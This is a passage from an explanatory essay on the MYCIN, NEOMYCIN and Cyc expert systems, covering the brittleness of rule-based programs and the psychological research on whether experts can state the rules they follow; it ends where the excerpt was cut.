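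Another MYCIN rule linked a very low white blood count to the same three bacteria. Anyone who knows the justification for the steroids rule would expect this, because a lack of white cells also weakens the body's defenses. But MYCIN did not connect the two rules. Physicians call a low white count leukopenia and regard it as a form of weakened immunity. MYCIN had no such concept, and its rule inferred the bacteria directly from the count.

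The program's WHY command showed what its rules left out. In one session, MYCIN asked whether the patient was a compromised host, and the user typed WHY three times. The program answered first that this would help determine whether the patient was immunosuppressed, then that immunosuppression would help determine whether he had received steroids, and finally that steroids would be evidence for *E. coli* and the other two bacteria. It could go no further because its rules didn't explain why steroids should favor those bacteria. A teacher would use the idea of a compromised host to explain the steroids rule, but this chain of rules used it only to save questions. If the patient was not compromised, the program could conclude, without asking, that he was not on steroids.

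The specialists relied on the strategy and the structure when they decided which conditions to write and in what order, but the rule format gave them no place to record either. More interviews, which the transfer view recommends, would have produced more rules with the strategy still implicit in them.

### The protein table

Rule 500 applies to patients with meningitis who have had a spinal tap. It uses the amount of protein in the fluid around the brain and spinal cord to assign certainty factors to four types of meningitis. A dash in the table means that the rule draws no conclusion.

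| Protein level | Bacterial | Viral | Fungal | Tuberculous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 41 | -0.5 | 0.7 | -0.6 | -0.5 |
| 41 to 100 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | – |
| 100 to 200 | 0.3 | – | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 200 to 300 | 0.4 | -0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 300 or more | 0.4 | -0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The rule has 18 certainty factors. Clancey (1982), in *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System*, reports that an expert summarized the idea behind them in one sentence, saying that he thinks of a viral infection when protein is below 40 and of bacterial, fungal or tuberculous meningitis when it is above 100. When pressed further, he said that low protein suggests an acute illness and high protein a severe or long-lasting one. He finally explained that an infection in the membranes around the brain and spinal cord stimulates protein production.

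A physician who knew this could judge whether the table's numbers made sense, but the table would be very hard to revise without that knowledge. For example, when the protein rises from 40 to 41, the certainty factor for bacterial meningitis goes from -0.5 to 0.1. Nothing in the expert's explanation suggests that the disease changes at that point. The jump comes from dividing a gradual relationship into five bands.

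### Four kinds of justification

The reasons behind MYCIN's rules were also of different types. Clancey sorted them into four:

- **Identification rules** classify a thing by its properties. If an organism is a gram-negative rod that grows without oxygen, it may be *Bacteroides* (0.6).
- **Causal rules** depend on a process of disease, as the steroids and alcoholic rules do. Sometimes medicine understands the process well, and sometimes it has only a correlation. Most of MYCIN's causal rules fall in between: physicians knew what led to what, but not the exact conditions under which it happened.
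- **World fact rules** use common knowledge. If the patient is male, he is not pregnant.
- **Domain fact rules** follow from medical definitions. If a patient took a drug by mouth and the gut absorbs it poorly, the patient has not received an adequate dose.

For three of these kinds of rule, telling a student which kind a rule is justifies it well enough. The rule that men are not pregnant, for example, needs no further explanation. Causal rules are harder to justify, and MYCIN's format did not mark which rules were causal.

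GUIDON did have some justifications, in notes the medical experts had written for it to display. The note on the rule linking burns to *Pseudomonas* explains how a burn becomes infected. The surface of the wound is sterile at first. Gram-negative bacteria, which include *Pseudomonas*, dominate it by the third day and have invaded the tissue underneath by the fifth.

The rule requires only that the patient have a serious burn. Somebody burned yesterday meets that condition, although according to the note, the dangerous bacteria have had little time to take hold. It may still be wise to treat for *Pseudomonas* early, since the infection is often fatal. But a student who read the note could ask how old the burn was. The program could print the note but did not use it when applying the rule.

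### Concept broadening

The missing categories also affected how the rule base grew. When rule authors have no term for an intermediate idea, they attach new rules to the nearest existing term, and its meaning gradually widens. Clancey called this "concept broadening".

One of MYCIN's central terms was "significant", which it applied to organisms. Over time the term came to cover two separate questions, whether there was evidence of an infection and whether the culture was free of contamination. Clancey found rules that went directly from a finding to "significant", without the intermediate conclusion "evidence of infection" that a careful author might have included.

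The program's advice did not suffer, because the engine needed only a link between the finding and the term the rule's author wanted to influence. But to predict what a new rule about significance would do, anyone changing the rules later had to know every sense in which earlier authors had used the word.

### NEOMYCIN

Clancey decided that notes and annotations were not enough, so he rebuilt the rule base with Reed Letsinger, the graduate student who had reanalyzed the blinded test. They called the new program NEOMYCIN. Clancey reports that working out what the rules meant took many hours with their original authors.

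NEOMYCIN separates the method of diagnosis from the medical facts. The medical part includes a classification of diseases, rules linking causes to effects, rules linking findings to diseases, and descriptions of each disease, such as where it occurs and how long it lasts. Screening facts, like the one about children and alcohol, are in separate rules. The method of diagnosis consists of meta-rules, which determine what to do next and don't refer to any particular disease.

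MYCIN already had some meta-rules, which Randall Davis, another member of the group, had designed. One of them made the program, for a pelvic abscess, try rules mentioning one group of bacteria before rules mentioning another. The first group causes such infections more often, but the meta-rule did not include this reason, and every other type of infection would have needed its own meta-rule. In NEOMYCIN, one general rule has the program pursue common causes and another has it pursue unusual ones. The program looks up which causes are common or unusual for the disease it is considering.

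Clancey and Letsinger give the sample case of a four-year-old boy with double vision. This symptom makes NEOMYCIN add meningitis to its list of possible diagnoses and prompt the user for how long the boy has had abnormal neurological signs. The answer, thirteen days, suggests chronic meningitis. Double vision can also mean raised pressure in the brain, so the program adds a brain mass, possibly an abscess, to the list. The user then mentions a headache, and the program prompts for whether the boy has a stiff neck, because a headache and a stiff neck together suggest meningitis.

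Chronic meningitis and a brain abscess are both long-lasting infections of the nervous system, but an abscess is in one place. A meta-rule tells the program that when two suspects differ in a feature like this, it should ask a question that separates them. It asks whether the boy has focal signs, meaning signs that point to one part of the brain. He has none. Later it checks whether he is a compromised host, learns that he has leukemia, and adds a fungus, *Cryptococcus*, as a possible cause. (The question about compromised hosts gave "alcoholic" as its first example, so the program did not entirely avoid raising alcoholism with a four-year-old.)

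A student can follow NEOMYCIN's diagnostic procedure and learn from it because the program can state the purpose of each question. Other builders could also reuse the procedure. Clancey later turned NEOMYCIN into HERACLES, a general program that keeps the procedure and accepts knowledge from other fields.

The separation also let the program cover more diseases. MYCIN did not have to raise the possibility of meningitis, because the physician using it had already suspected the disease and ordered the tests. For a patient with a headache and a fever, MYCIN could check whether the findings fitted an infection it covered, but it had no knowledge of tumors or other causes of the same symptoms. Working through every disease from the top of the classification was practical with two or three infections but not with many more diseases, so NEOMYCIN needed a way to choose what to look into.

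The evidence that NEOMYCIN diagnosed better than MYCIN is very weak. Clancey and Letsinger report that preliminary runs gave comparable results with fewer questions. They give no scores or number of cases, and the sample case used a reduced version with only one or two rules for most diseases. They had simplified some of MYCIN's rules and recognized this might have changed the program's performance, so they planned a proper comparison. A 1984 revision of the paper still describes that comparison as future work. The results suggest that the reorganization did no obvious harm, but they don't show that it made diagnosis more accurate.

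NEOMYCIN also left the problem of the tetracycline rule unsolved. It stored justifications as text for explaining its rules to students. In the 1982 report, Clancey compared it with five other well-known programs and found that none of them used support knowledge in their reasoning. Such a program could display the reason for a rule but could not determine when that reason did not apply to a particular patient.

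### How far the criticism goes

Clancey thought the context and screening clauses in MYCIN's rules misrepresented expert reasoning, but that the link at the core of a rule, from alcoholism to *Diplococcus* or from steroids to *E. coli*, was "a psychologically valid association". Experienced physicians do jump directly from a finding to a possible cause.

He considered rewriting the rules so that the program would work through each step of an infection, but gave reasons against it. A physician usually cannot observe how an organism entered the body or which route it took. More often she infers this from the diagnosis. A program that had to establish every step first would spend its time on questions that nobody could answer. A medical student may need the full account of a disease to understand why a new rule makes sense, but reasoning through it for every patient would be inefficient.

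According to Clancey, experts use causal knowledge mainly to explain strange findings and to check that a diagnosis fits the rest of the case. If an organism that normally lives in the mouth turns up in the heart, a physician will wonder how it got there and may ask about recent dental work. When she already has a diagnosis, she may check it by noting that the patient has pneumonia, so the bacteria could have entered the blood from the lungs. She also uses causal knowledge when she can no longer make sense of a case. Physicians needed it for a fungal meningitis that appeared in the San Francisco Bay Area, where the disease usually affected people who had traveled elsewhere.

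Clancey therefore recommended taking strategy and structure out of the rules and stating them separately, because the expert uses them all the time. But he recommended keeping the direct links from findings to causes and recording the support for them alongside, even if it partly repeats what the links already contain.

He also credited the rule format for MYCIN's success. Because the format was uniform, the group could add knowledge easily and test the program quickly, at a time when hardly anyone knew how to build such a system. And because the rules were explicit, he could analyze them and find their flaws.

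Programmers often called rules like MYCIN's "compiled knowledge", direct links from data to conclusions that leave out the steps in between. The term suggests that the expert once reasoned through those steps and later learned to skip them. Clancey thought this was often wrong. Many physicians could not readily justify the rules they followed, and he suggested that an expert might know the causal model behind a rule only incompletely, or might never have learned it.

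## What happens on cases the rules did not foresee, and did deeper knowledge help?

A physician who never learned the reason for a rule can still follow it safely with ordinary patients, and so can a program. The reason matters when something unusual about a case makes the rule wrong. Expert systems often failed abruptly on cases outside the conditions their builders had assumed, a weakness known as brittleness. John McCarthy, a Stanford computer scientist, had argued since 1958 that programs need common sense. In the lecture *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense*, McCarthy (1984) called expert systems brittle because they are hard to extend beyond the scope their designers had in mind and usually do not recognize their own limits.

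### Two weeks of tetracycline

McCarthy's example was a patient with cholera. If a user tells MYCIN that the patient has cholera bacteria in his intestines, it recommends two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely die of fluid loss from severe diarrhea long before the two weeks were up.

This was a demonstration rather than a hospital accident. McCarthy gives no transcript, so it is unclear whether he ran the case himself.

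He explains the failure by noting that MYCIN can have information about bacteria, symptoms, tests, sites of infection, antibiotics and treatments, but not about doctors, hospitals, illness or death. Later in the lecture, in *Common Sense Knowledge*, he adds that MYCIN goes directly from facts about a patient to a recommended treatment, without predicting what the treatment will do. A user cannot ask it what will happen if the patient takes penicillin, or when the patient will be well enough to go home. The physicians who supplied the rules had thought about the effects of treatment, but gave the program only their conclusions.

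A program would have to compare two simultaneous processes to detect what is wrong with the cholera advice. The antibiotic kills the bacteria while the damaged intestines lose fluid, and the fluid loss is likely to kill the patient first. The methods McCarthy knew of for representing events in a program treated each event as turning one situation into the next. They did not cover overlapping events, and he called this a major unsolved problem.

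McCarthy acknowledged that the physician in his example would presumably know that the diarrhea needed treatment and would look elsewhere for how to treat it. He thought MYCIN did reasonably well without common sense, provided its user had some and understood the program's limits. An audience member suggested that a patient is safe only if at least two of the three parties (program, physician and patient) have common sense. McCarthy replied that the physician "is supposed to supply the common sense", and that it was not clear whether MYCIN needed any.

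This reply depends on the physician noticing that the advice is incomplete and knowing what to add. That is easy with cholera, because nobody can overlook the diarrhea. But MYCIN's builders wanted it to substitute for a specialist when none was available, so its users would often be physicians less able to detect a subtler omission.

McCarthy asked experts in the field whether it would be appropriate to sell MYCIN on cassettes to doctors with home computers. Some said yes, if somebody kept it up to date. MYCIN had no information on the bacteria that cause Legionnaires' disease, for example, because researchers came to understand them only after the program was finished. Others said it was nowhere near usable because it could not recognize its own limits. McCarthy suspected that the second opinion partly reflected programmers' habit of assuming users are idiots.

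When a user entered a bacterium that was not in its vocabulary, MYCIN replied "unrecognized response". It was therefore safer in one respect with Legionnaires' disease, for which it had no entry and stopped, than with cholera, for which it had an entry and went on to give advice.

### Meningitis carried by the wind

Cholera was outside the field MYCIN was built for, but Clancey's example of a case the rules could not handle was within it. The fungus *Coccidioides*, found in the soil of California's San Joaquin Valley, can cause meningitis. One of MYCIN's rules for fungal meningitis requires, among other conditions, that the patient has been to an area where this fungus is common.

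In the late 1970s, coccidioides meningitis appeared in the San Francisco Bay Area, well outside the valley. Clancey writes that people would say such a case "violates all the rules". Newspapers reported that unusual southeasterly winds had carried the organism from the valley, so people could catch the disease without going there.

Medical records support the main part of this account. *Tempest From Tehachapi Takes Toll or Coccidioides Conveyed Aloft and Afar* (Pappagianis and Einstein, 1978) describes a windstorm that blew through Kern County, at the southern end of the valley, on December 20, 1977. Large numbers of people fell ill in early and mid-January, including many to the north and west who had not been near the storm. Clancey gives no date, but this is probably the same event. The outbreak was real, but MYCIN's failure is hypothetical, since Clancey does not say that anyone ran the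 program on these patients.

The rule uses travel as a proxy for breathing in the fungus, which causes the illness. Travel is a good proxy because people who have inhaled the fungus have usually been where it lives, and the clinical reference MedLink still calls a comprehensive travel history essential for this diagnosis. The storm broke the usual connection between travel and exposure without changing how the disease works.

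If a Bay Area physician had answered MYCIN's travel question truthfully, the rule would not have applied. A physician who knew about the storm could have made it apply by typing a false answer. An expert could also have added a condition about wind, but only after somebody had worked out what was happening. The physician in Clancey's account can work this out because she has some idea of how people catch the disease and can ask how else the fungus might have reached a patient.

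### The car with measles

The best-known stories about brittleness come from the computer scientist Douglas Lenat. *Common Sense Reasoning* (Panton, Matuszek and colleagues, 2006), which Lenat co-wrote, repeats two of them. In the first, an expert system approves a car loan for an applicant who said he was 18 years old and had held the same job for twenty years.

In the second, a user describes a 1969 Chevrolet to a program that diagnoses skin diseases. The user reports reddish-brown spots on the body, with no more on the trunk than elsewhere. The program concludes that the patient has measles.

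Panton and colleagues present both stories as things that happened, but do not name the programs or the lender, or give a date. They credit both stories to a 1990 book by Lenat and R. V. Guha.

The measles story is older than that book. Lenat and Feigenbaum wrote in *On the Thresholds of Knowledge* (1987) that a skin disease program "might decide" that a ten-year-old car with reddish spots had measles. This is the earliest dated version found, and it is hypothetical, so the story was most likely invented as an illustration, with the dialogue and the Chevrolet added later.

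Lenat also told other versions of this story. In *Artificial Intelligence as Common Sense Knowledge*, an undated talk from about the same time, he claims that if you ask MYCIN to help treat a broken bicycle, it will output the kind of meningitis the bicycle is most likely to have. In WIRED's interview *CYC-O*, the example is a rusted-out car, and the diagnosis is again meningitis.

The 1990 book is the earliest traceable source for the loan story. The story may describe a real lender's program, a test somebody set up, or something Lenat invented, and the later retelling does not make clear which.

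Even as an invention, the car story describes a real limitation. MYCIN had no way to represent what sort of thing a patient is, so a user could not have told it that the patient was a bicycle. But the user has to make a deliberate effort to produce the mistake. The measles dialogue works only because "body" and "trunk" can also refer to parts of a car, and nobody is likely to consult a skin disease program about a car by accident.

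The loan story is more relevant to everyday use because people often make typing errors. The applicant may have meant two years, or twenty months. Panton and colleagues point out that if someone transposed a patient's age and weight in a medical record, the patient could receive a dangerous drug dose. A programmer could catch the loan error with a single line comparing the applicant's age with his years of employment. But someone has to think of each such check in advance, just as someone would have had to think of the exceptions to MYCIN's tetracycline rule.

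### Cyc and the knowledge nobody writes down

Lenat wanted programs to have the general knowledge to work out such checks themselves. Lenat and Feigenbaum compare an expert system's competence to a high plateau with a cliff at its edge. People's knowledge has limits too, but their plateau is broader and its slope gentler, because they can fall back on layers of weaker, more general knowledge. An engineer with an unfamiliar faulty circuit can try general electronics, look for a fault by analogy with a leaking water pipe, or turn the device off and on a few times.

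Lenat and Feigenbaum's Breadth Hypothesis holds that intelligent behavior often requires falling back on increasingly general knowledge or drawing analogies from distant fields. They admitted having less evidence for it than for their main claim, that expert systems get most of their power from specific knowledge.

Lenat began building Cyc, a store of this general knowledge, in 1984 at a research consortium in Austin, Texas. His team wrote it by hand. In his talk, Lenat describes going through a one-volume encyclopedia and asking what the writer of each article had taken for granted. One passage said that Napoleon died on St. Helena and that the news greatly saddened Wellington. Any reader can tell that Wellington outlived Napoleon, because only a living person can be saddened by news, so an encyclopedia writer doesn't need to explain it. Lenat estimated that the work would take a decade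 and about 250 person-years.

*CYC* (Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd, 1985) shows how this knowledge could help an expert system. Suppose an expert enters the rule that if a doctor asks a patient "do you have X?" and the patient says yes, then the patient has X. The rule can fail when a patient lies about something embarrassing, such as a family history of insanity. In an ordinary expert system, somebody would have to trace a wrong diagnosis to this rule and add an exception listing the things people lie about. The list would need revising whenever people became embarrassed about something new.

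Cyc would look for the exceptions as follows:

1. It asks the expert to explain each term it does not recognize. The expert places "asked in interview" under a concept that Cyc already has, querying.
2. It looks up what querying involves. Querying is a kind of two-way communication, in which one person asks and the other remembers something and tells it.
3. It collects the conditions attached to these general concepts. Communication requires that the listener can understand the message and that the speaker wants to convey it. Remembering has to be accurate.
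4. It negates each condition to get a way in which the rule could fail. The patient may not have understood the question, may not have wanted to give the true answer, or may have misremembered it. The doctor may have misunderstood the reply, misremembered what it meant, or not really wanted to ask the question.
5. It can use other general knowledge to shorten the list. Doctors provide a service to patients, so a doctor is unlikely to be misleading a patient on purpose.

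None of the knowledge in steps 2 to 4 is medical, so Cyc could use the same reasoning to find where a rule about interviewing loan applicants might fail. This is an advantage over writing exceptions one at a time. But the program can't determine from a list of possible failures which one has happened. It would still need some sign that this particular patient was lying.

The list also has no natural end. The patient may be deaf, or the room may be noisy, and in his talk Lenat adds that the doctor may not be a doctor. Lenat and colleagues accept that nobody can describe a complicated action completely. Cyc's exceptions also depend on conditions that somebody has entered. If nobody had recorded that memory can be inaccurate, Cyc could not have suggested that the patient misremembered.

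The Cyc team also had to deal with exceptions to its general knowledge. Dogs have four legs, for example, but some have lost one. Panton and colleagues explain that most of Cyc's statements are therefore true either without exception or only by default, and that new information can override the defaults. A very large collection of statements also contains contradictions, such as that vampires have sharp teeth and that there are no vampires. Cyc therefore divides its knowledge into contexts called microtheories, each of which only has to be consistent with itself.

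In one example, Cyc uses the general fact that inanimate objects cannot run marathons to prove that the Earth cannot run one. Similarly, a skin disease program would not diagnose a Chevrolet with measles if it could use the facts that a Chevrolet is inanimate and that inanimate objects do not get diseases.

Lenat (1995) recalls that he and Mary Shepherd started Cyc "knowing we had little chance of success". They planned to enter knowledge by hand only until the mid-1990s, when they expected Cyc to know enough to start learning more from text. But Cycorp, the company that develops Cyc, wrote in *Cyc is a revolutionary AI platform* (2021) that its team had been "painstakingly" writing down knowledge for 35 years and had reached tens of millions of rules. In his talk from the 1980s, Lenat had estimated that the common sense every child has amounts to about half a million things. Facts and rules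 may not be comparable, but the task clearly took much longer than he had planned.

Cycorp's rule count comes from promotional material and measures how much people have put into Cyc. Lenat started the project to prevent expert systems from failing on unexpected cases, and the count does not show how often Cyc prevents such failures.

### Causal models

The other remedy stays within the expert system's own field, but adds an account of the processes behind its rules. A causal model of this kind would contain the steps that link travel to coccidioides meningitis. A simple version, invented here for illustration, might have four:

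1. The fungus lives in the valley's soil.
2. Wind raises dust that contains it.
3. A person in the dust breathes it in.
4. The infection starts in the lungs and, in a few people, spreads to the membranes around the brain.

Suppose a laboratory finds the fungus in the spinal fluid of a woman who has never left San Francisco. MYCIN's travel rule does not apply to her. A program with the causal model can work backward from the infection to step 3, which requires the woman and the dust to have been in the same place. People usually meet this condition by going to the valley, but wind could also have carried the dust to her, so the program can ask about recent winds.

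This works only if the model's builder has recorded that dust can travel that far. A builder who had never heard of such a storm might have written that the dust stays in the valley, which is close enough to true in most years. The model would then fail on the same patients as the rule, despite its more detailed account of the disease, because of an unstated assumption about the weather.

There is better evidence that causal knowledge would have helped INTERNIST-1, which wrongly attributed a patient's low potassium to a brain disturbance. If its disease profiles had recorded that low potassium helps cause such a disturbance, the program would at least have had a basis for continuing to search for what had lowered the potassium.

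Causal knowledge would not necessarily have helped with cholera. A program that chose treatments using Clancey's standard account of infection could search for a way to stop the organism from multiplying, find tetracycline, and give the same advice as MYCIN. To do better, the program would need a model that included fluid loss and how quickly that loss kills.

Clancey's analysis of MYCIN's rules also gives reasons for caution. He called his choice of steps to explain the tetracycline rule arbitrary, and noted that they leave out the conditions under which the drug binds to bone. Physicians fill in most steps of an infection by assuming that the body is working normally. A program that makes the same assumption will be wrong when the body is not working normally, unless it has other evidence against the assumption.

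Clancey thought causal principles were "good to fall back on when you've lost grasp on the problem". Lenat and Feigenbaum similarly thought people fell back on general knowledge, but Clancey had medical knowledge in mind.

### Is causal knowledge deeper?

Researchers often called causal models "deep" knowledge and rules like MYCIN's "shallow". These labels imply that the models and rules contain different kinds of knowledge, and that programs with deep knowledge cope better with new situations.

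The first claim is doubtful. A research plan under Feigenbaum's name acknowledges that his group had encoded causal knowledge in rules "without separating it from empirical associations". MYCIN's steroids rule, for example, depends on the fact that steroids weaken the immune response. A causal model also eventually reaches steps it does not explain. If it includes the fact that steroids weaken the immune response but not how they do so, that part of the model is as shallow as any rule.

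Distinguishing programs by how they can use their knowledge is more useful. McCarthy's example is the fact that colliding objects often make a noise. A person can use this fact to make a noise, avoid making one, explain one, or explain why there was none. A rule in an expert system usually ties a fact to just one use.

Bobrow and colleagues make a similar point about an ordinary payroll program. It contains a good deal of knowledge about taxes, but a programmer would have to recode it before it could give tax advice.

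By this standard, the same medical fact can be deep knowledge in one program and shallow in another, depending on how the program uses it. NEOMYCIN could only display the reasons for its rules. A program that could use those reasons to predict a treatment's effects, or to decide when a rule no longer applied, would have deeper knowledge.

The evidence for the second claim, that deep knowledge copes better with new situations, is thin. Clancey's 1982 comparison provides none, because no program in it reasoned with support knowledge. The failures described here also do not prove that rules are the wrong format. An expert could have fixed MYCIN's cholera advice by adding an ordinary rule that recommended replacing lost fluids. MYCIN lacked a piece of knowledge that its builders could also have left out of a causal model.

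The main argument for causal models is that they may cover cases nobody thought of when building them. Finding out how often they do requires testing them on new cases. McCarthy already knew how cholera kills when he described MYCIN's mistake, and Clancey already knew about the wind. Identifying the knowledge a program needed after somebody has explained the case is much easier than deciding beforehand what to include.

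## Do experts know the rules they follow?

MYCIN's builders could encode only what its physicians told them, and those answers left out most of the reasons behind the rules. Whether better questions would have produced better rules depends on why the answers fell short. There are three main explanations:

- **Omission.** The expert knows the missing steps but skips them, because they seem obvious or because nobody asked. Better interviewing should recover them, and the rule base should keep improving as the questions do.
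- **Compilation.** The expert once reasoned through the steps, but practice has replaced them with a direct link from findings to conclusion. An interviewer can still get the findings and the conclusion. For the steps in between, it would be better to ask someone who is still learning, or to watch the expert on a case unusual enough to slow her down.
- **No rules.** Skilled judgment does not consist of following rules, so there are no missing rules to recover. Better interviewing will produce more rules, and some may be useful, but they will not describe how the expert decides.

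The last explanation draws on tacit knowledge, which is knowledge a person uses but does not, or cannot, put into words. Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, said that "we can know more than we can tell". One of his examples was riding a bicycle. A cyclist who starts to tip over steers into the fall, and for a given angle of lean, the sharpness of the curve has to be inversely proportional to the square of the speed. Few cyclists know this, and learning it would not help them stay upright. So a rule can correctly describe a skill even if the skilled person has never used the rule.

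### Physicians who could not justify their rules

Clancey's doubts about the term "compiled knowledge" came from asking physicians to justify rules that they believed and followed. Physicians "very often can't explain why" the rules are correct. Some did give reasons, but so slowly and tentatively that Clancey concluded they were not reporting steps they had consciously followed.

Calling a rule "compiled" can mean just that someone could now expand it into steps, as Clancey did with the tetracycline rule. The compilation explanation also requires that the expert once worked through those steps. A physician who learned the rule from a teacher who gave no reasons never did, and an engineer who wants the reasons would do better to ask a pharmacologist. Peter Szolovits, another researcher on medical programs, thought that students do use first principles and that these are later "compiled out"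 of an expert's reasoning. Both accounts could be right, but about different rules.

Clancey does not say how many physicians he asked, or about which rules. A physician who can't justify a rule can still state it, so Clancey's observation about support knowledge doesn't show whether the physicians had stated their rules accurately.

Other evidence from MYCIN suggests that experts omitted knowledge they had. The expert behind the protein table eventually explained it because someone kept pressing him. *The Evolution of MYCIN's Rule Form* also reports that physicians who tried the developing program complained about the order of its questions. They were used to discussing where, when and how someone had taken a culture as soon as the culture came up, so the builders had the program ask those questions immediately. The physicians could easily describe their normal practice once they saw a program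 depart from it, so showing experts a mistake may draw out knowledge that asking them for rules does not.

### Mistaken reports of one's own reasons

An interviewer also has to assume that the reason an expert gives is the one that influenced her. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argue that people are often wrong about what influenced them.

In one study, 52 passersby at a store judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody mentioned position as a reason. When the interviewer asked directly whether position had mattered, nearly everyone said no.

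In another study, 81 male students memorized pairs of words and then did a word association task. The researchers had chosen eight of the pairs to prompt particular answers. For example, "ocean-moon" was meant to make students more likely to say "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. The pairs doubled the frequency of such answers, from 10% to 20%. Students remembered nearly all the pairs but almost never gave them as a reason for their answers. Instead, they said things like "My mother uses Tide". When the researchers asked specifically about the pairs, about a third of the students said the pairs had probably affected their answers, but these were often not the students who had been influenced. For some answers, more than twice as many students reported an influence as the researchers estimated had been influenced.

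People can also believe that something influenced their judgment when it had no effect. Ninety students watched a short film, and some of them heard a power saw running outside the room. The noise had no detectable effect on their ratings of the film, but 55% of those who heard it said it had lowered at least one rating. An expert who made the same kind of mistake would give an engineer a rule with an unnecessary condition.

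Nisbett and Wilson propose that people explain their responses by judging what would plausibly cause a response like theirs, using theories picked up from their culture or from experience, rather than by examining what happened in their minds. If so, outsiders should be able to guess the reasons as well as the people themselves can report them.

Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this by having women read a long file on an applicant for a counseling job. They varied five facts, such as whether the applicant was attractive, had excellent grades, or had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. The women rated the applicant on four qualities and said how each fact had affected their ratings. Other people, who had not read the file, guessed what the effects would be.

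| Quality rated | Correlation of readers' reports with the actual effects | Correlation of readers' reports with outsiders' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Sympathy | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| Likability | -0.31 | 0.89 |

The readers' reports were accurate only about intelligence, where most people already know what is supposed to count. On all four qualities, their reports resembled the guesses of people who had no private information.

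This is suggestive, but each correlation rests on only five pairs of averages, one for each fact, and an average can hide individuals who knew well what had influenced them. Critics who reanalyzed the data found clear evidence that the women had some access to their own reasoning. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) calls Nisbett and Wilson's review of earlier research selective, and argues that participants may have been responding to what they thought the experimenters wanted. Nisbett and Wilson accept that some people may have denied an influence to avoid looking foolish, and that a student who mentioned his mother's detergent may have been right that it contributed.

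They deliberately looked for situations in which people would be mistaken, so their studies can't show how often people are mistaken in general. (They were not good at finding them. Most of the influences they expected to matter had no effect.)

The participants in these studies were shoppers and students. For experts, Nisbett and Wilson rely on a 1971 review of research in which clinical psychologists diagnosed patients from test scores and stockbrokers rated stocks. The researchers compared the weight the experts said they gave each piece of information with the weight it had in their decisions. There were serious discrepancies, but nearly all the studies found at least some agreement. Nisbett and Wilson suspect that the experts were remembering rules from their training and could have stated the same weights before seeing any cases.

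If that is right, an expert may give an interviewer textbook rules that she has partly stopped using. She may well follow a rule she states, but the only way to find out is to compare it with her decisions.

### When people can report their thinking

Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, reply that the accuracy of a report depends on what the interviewer asks and when. In their model, people can report what they are paying attention to because short-term memory holds it for a while. An adult who adds 3 and 4 retrieves 7 from memory and has nothing else to report. If she multiplies 17 by 45 in her head, she has to hold intermediate results such as 315, and she can report them.

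On this account, the best method is to have people say what they are thinking while they work on a particular problem, without explaining their thoughts, because a request for reasons makes them think about things they would otherwise have ignored. The next best is to ask them immediately afterward what they were thinking. Asking how they generally solve such problems invites them to theorize.

Ericsson and Simon argue that the studies in Nisbett and Wilson's review broke these rules. In some, researchers asked people why they had behaved differently from the average, or how they would have reacted to a story with a passage removed. People could not have answered from memory because they had never thought about the comparison. In many studies, the researchers also waited too long before asking, although Nisbett and Wilson say that in almost all of their research they asked immediately, often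 within seconds.

The two sides also disagree about an experiment from 1931. Norman Maier hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for a person to hold one and reach the other, and asked people to tie the ends together. When they were stuck, he casually set one cord swinging. They typically tied a weight to a cord and swung it like a pendulum within 45 seconds of this hint. Fewer than a third reported that the hint had helped, even after persistent questioning. Ericsson and Simon point out that everyone who described reaching the solution in more than one step mentioned the hint. Those who did not mention it said the idea had come all at once, which may mean they had no intermediate steps to report.

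Reports made during a task can be extremely accurate. In a card-sorting experiment that Ericsson and Simon cite, people stated a rule before placing each card, and the placement matched the rule in all but 11 of 34,408 trials. But these were simple rules that people had just worked out, so the result does not show that physicians can report their rules as reliably. Later research on several tasks found that people forgot or invented a good deal when they described their thinking afterward, so researchers need to check such reports against behavior.

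The stockings study is a harder case for both sides. If the shoppers never noticed the stockings' position, Ericsson and Simon's model also implies that they could not report it. An expert could likewise be influenced by how sick a patient looks without noticing it, and thinking aloud would not reveal that influence. Ericsson and Simon also cite observations that chess grandmasters tend not to mention information that leads them directly to a move.

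MYCIN's builders followed part of this advice when they worked through particular patients with their physicians, but went against it by asking for a justification of every question and decision. However, they needed rules that would choose suitable drugs, and a medically sound justification can provide such a rule even if it wasn't the physician's actual reason.

### Getting better without being able to explain

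Experts' reports may also fall short because some skills never begin as stated knowledge. Berry and Broadbent (1984), in *On the Relationship between Task Performance and Associated Verbalizable Knowledge*, report three experiments in which people learned to control a simple computer simulation. In one simulation, a sugar factory, the participant chose the number of workers each turn and tried to keep output at a target. The program used a formula that it did not reveal:

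output = 2 × workers - previous output

Output is in thousands of tons and workers are in hundreds. The program also added or subtracted a random amount of up to 1,000 tons. Suppose the factory has just produced 6,000 tons and the participant hires 800 workers. Ignoring the random part, the next output is 2 × 8 - 6 = 10, or 10,000 tons. If the participant keeps the same 800 workers, output falls back to 6,000 tons, then rises to 10,000 again. Someone who assumes that a steady workforce produces steady output will find this baffling.

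Practice made people significantly better at controlling the simulations but no better at answering written questions about how they worked. Instruction improved people's answers, but it improved their control only when they also had to talk aloud during the task.

This is better evidence for the "no rules" explanation than anything from MYCIN. The participants had not worked out the formula and then forgotten it through practice, so compilation does not explain why they could not describe it. Omission does not easily explain it either, because the questionnaire asked them directly.

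But the questions may not have matched what people had learned. A participant might remember that 900 workers kept output at 9,000 tons, and hire 900 whenever output was 9,000. This is a good rule that she could tell an engineer, but it would not help her much with questions about other situations. *Can Dynamic Control Task Knowledge be Communicated?* (1997) discusses the difficulty of testing whether such knowledge is explicit. Sanderson (1989), in *Verbalizable knowledge and skilled task performance*, ran four experiments to determine when skill and verbal knowledge are associated.

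The factory task also differs from medicine because the participants who practiced it received no theory of sugar production, whereas physicians spend years learning explicit facts about disease.

### The Dreyfus argument

The best-known argument that experts do not follow rules came from Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher at Berkeley, and his brother Stuart, who taught operations research there. Feigenbaum had claimed that professionals do almost all their thinking by reasoning. In the 1980s the brothers countered with an account of how people acquire a skill in five stages. Driving was one of their examples:

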